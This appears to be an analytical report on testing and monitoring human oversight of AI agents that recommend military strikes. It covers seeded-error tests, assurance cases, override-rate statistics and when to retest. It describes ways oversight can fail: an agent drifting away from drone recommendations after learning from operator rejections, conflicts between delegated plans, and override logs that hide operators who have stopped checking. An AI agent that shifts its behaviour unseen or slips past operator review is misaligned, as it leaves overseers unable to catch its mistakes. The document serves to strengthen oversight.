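Failures at each step need different remedies. In six cases, the operator noticed a problem but accepted the recommendation anyway. Testers should ask why in a debriefing, because the operator may have thought only a superior could reject it. In three cases, the override came too late, so the unit might need a faster menu or fewer recommendations. In nine cases, the operator replaced one bad plan with another and may need better information about the alternatives. Holding fire counts as a sound replacement for a recommendation to strike a mislabelled milk lorry.

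Testers should check whether each override stops the action it was meant to stop. The reject button may work while the order is on the screen but do nothing once the order has gone out. If a recall takes two minutes to reach a drone that is one minute from its target, it will arrive too late.

Judges should agree on acceptable answers before the test and score the replacement plans without knowing who wrote them. The unit can also score the operators and the software separately on similar problems to see whether the team does better than either alone.

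### Software that changes after the test

A test result supports using the software only if the software behaves in the field as it did in the test. Richard and colleagues set out this reasoning as an assurance case, which has a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. The claim might be that this unit's operators miss fewer than 5 per cent of wrong vehicle labels in clear weather, at up to one recommendation a minute. The evidence comes from the 60 seeded errors. The argument is an explanation of why the test resembles the unit's real work.

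Their review of 240 testing practices found that this argument is the weak point in testing AI agents. Testers need enough limits on a system's behaviour for a sample to represent the whole, but they don't need to list everything the system might do. An agent's memory, tools and delegation of work weaken those limits.

Suppose an operator spends a month rejecting an agent's drone recommendations and choosing artillery instead. An agent that remembers this may stop recommending drones, even when a drone would be better. The operators were tested with an agent that had not yet learned to do this, so their results may not show whether they would catch the mistake.

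Agents can also choose sources and tools while running, and other agents can join the system after testers have certified it. A test in which the agent used three databases provides little evidence of how operators will cope with mistakes from a fourth.

Delegation can produce errors even when every agent does its job correctly. One agent might send a drone to a launcher because it is the fastest option, while another plans a convoy's route assuming the same drone is watching the road. Each plan makes sense alone, so an operator who sees them separately may not notice the conflict.

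Testers can reduce some of these problems by saving a copy of the agent's memory and a list of its tools, so that everyone knows which version the results describe. They can also run the same case 20 times to see how much the answer varies. They can plant errors in the agent's sources, such as a duplicated report, instead of writing a false final paragraph. The agent may correct some of these errors itself, so if testers plant 100 and 60 reach the screen, the operators' score should count only those 60.

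Richard and colleagues name human supervision as a research priority but do not assess it in detail, partly because the practices they reviewed did not include studies of people and partly because supervision depends on first showing that the system is stable. The seeded-error test would supply some of the missing evidence about people, but only for the version of the agent that the unit tested.

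Richard and colleagues are more optimistic about narrow claims than broad ones, provided that testing methods mature. Even if a unit can't show that an agent is safe for battle management in general, it might be able to show that the agent only proposes moves for unarmed drones in one sector, and that a fixed rule blocks any move that would leave a patrol without cover. Where evidence isn't available, Richard and colleagues want someone to take responsibility for the remaining uncertainty and set the conditions under which the approval expires.

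### Monitoring after fielding

KJZZ reports that three of the ten officials in the GAO survey did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Without monitoring, a unit can't tell whether its test results still apply.

The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, because the software can log every acceptance and rejection. But the same rate can have opposite causes. Suppose that a unit handles 1,000 recommendations a month, and that its override rate falls from 10 per cent in January to 4 per cent in June. The software may have improved, or the operators may have stopped checking:

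| | January | June, if the software improved | June, if operators check less |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong recommendations** | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| **Wrong ones overridden** | 80 | 24 | 30 |
| **Right ones overridden** | 20 | 16 | 10 |
| **Override rate** | 10% | 4% | 4% |
| **Wrong ones followed** | 20 | 6 | 70 |

The June log would look the same whether operators had stopped checking or the software had improved, but in the first case operators would have followed more than ten times as many wrong recommendations. To find out which happened, the unit can investigate a random sample of the 960 recommendations that operators accepted. A sample of 100 would contain about seven wrong ones in the first case and, on average, fewer than one in the second. This works only if investigators can establish afterwards whether each recommendation was correct.

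An override rate is more useful as a prompt to look further. If one shift overrides 12 per cent of recommendations and another overrides 2 per cent on similar work, a supervisor should compare how the two shifts check them. A sudden rise in overrides after an update may mean that the new version makes more mistakes, or only that its recommendations are unfamiliar.

Response times can also show whether operators are reading the recommendations. If recommendations take 10 seconds to read and an operator approves most of them in three, the operator can't be reading them properly. A log of which sources operators opened helps show whether they checked anything, though opening the radio log doesn't prove that anyone read it. Units should also record near misses, in which someone caught a mistake late or by luck. The repository in the Senate bill would let units learn from each other's near misses,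 if crews could report them without fear of blame.

### When to test again

For weapons, Directive 3000.09 requires the services to watch for changes in the design or operating environment that call for more testing. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. A unit could apply the same list to software that only makes recommendations, and add high operator turnover and a faster pace than the one it tested.

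A switch from consent mode to veto mode is also a reason to retest, because an operator who reliably rejects bad proposals may still fail to stop one that goes ahead without approval. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon revised its unpublished targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envisage systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. A Pentagon official said in response that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

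For agents, setting an expiry date for the unit's approval may work better than listing the changes that would end it, because an agent's memory changes constantly and without notice. The unit could set its approval to expire after three months, or sooner if the agent gains a new tool.

A retest after a small change can be smaller than the first test. If operators caught all of 29 seeded errors, that would show a miss rate below 10 per cent. If that limit is too high for decisions about strikes, the unit could use the new version only for moving unarmed drones until it has finished a larger test.

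The Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new commercial models may leave too little time for this test. At three seeded errors a shift and one shift a day, a unit needs 20 days to collect 60 results, even if it receives the model on release day. If a newer model arrives a month after the first, the unit will have had only ten days to use the first model after testing it.
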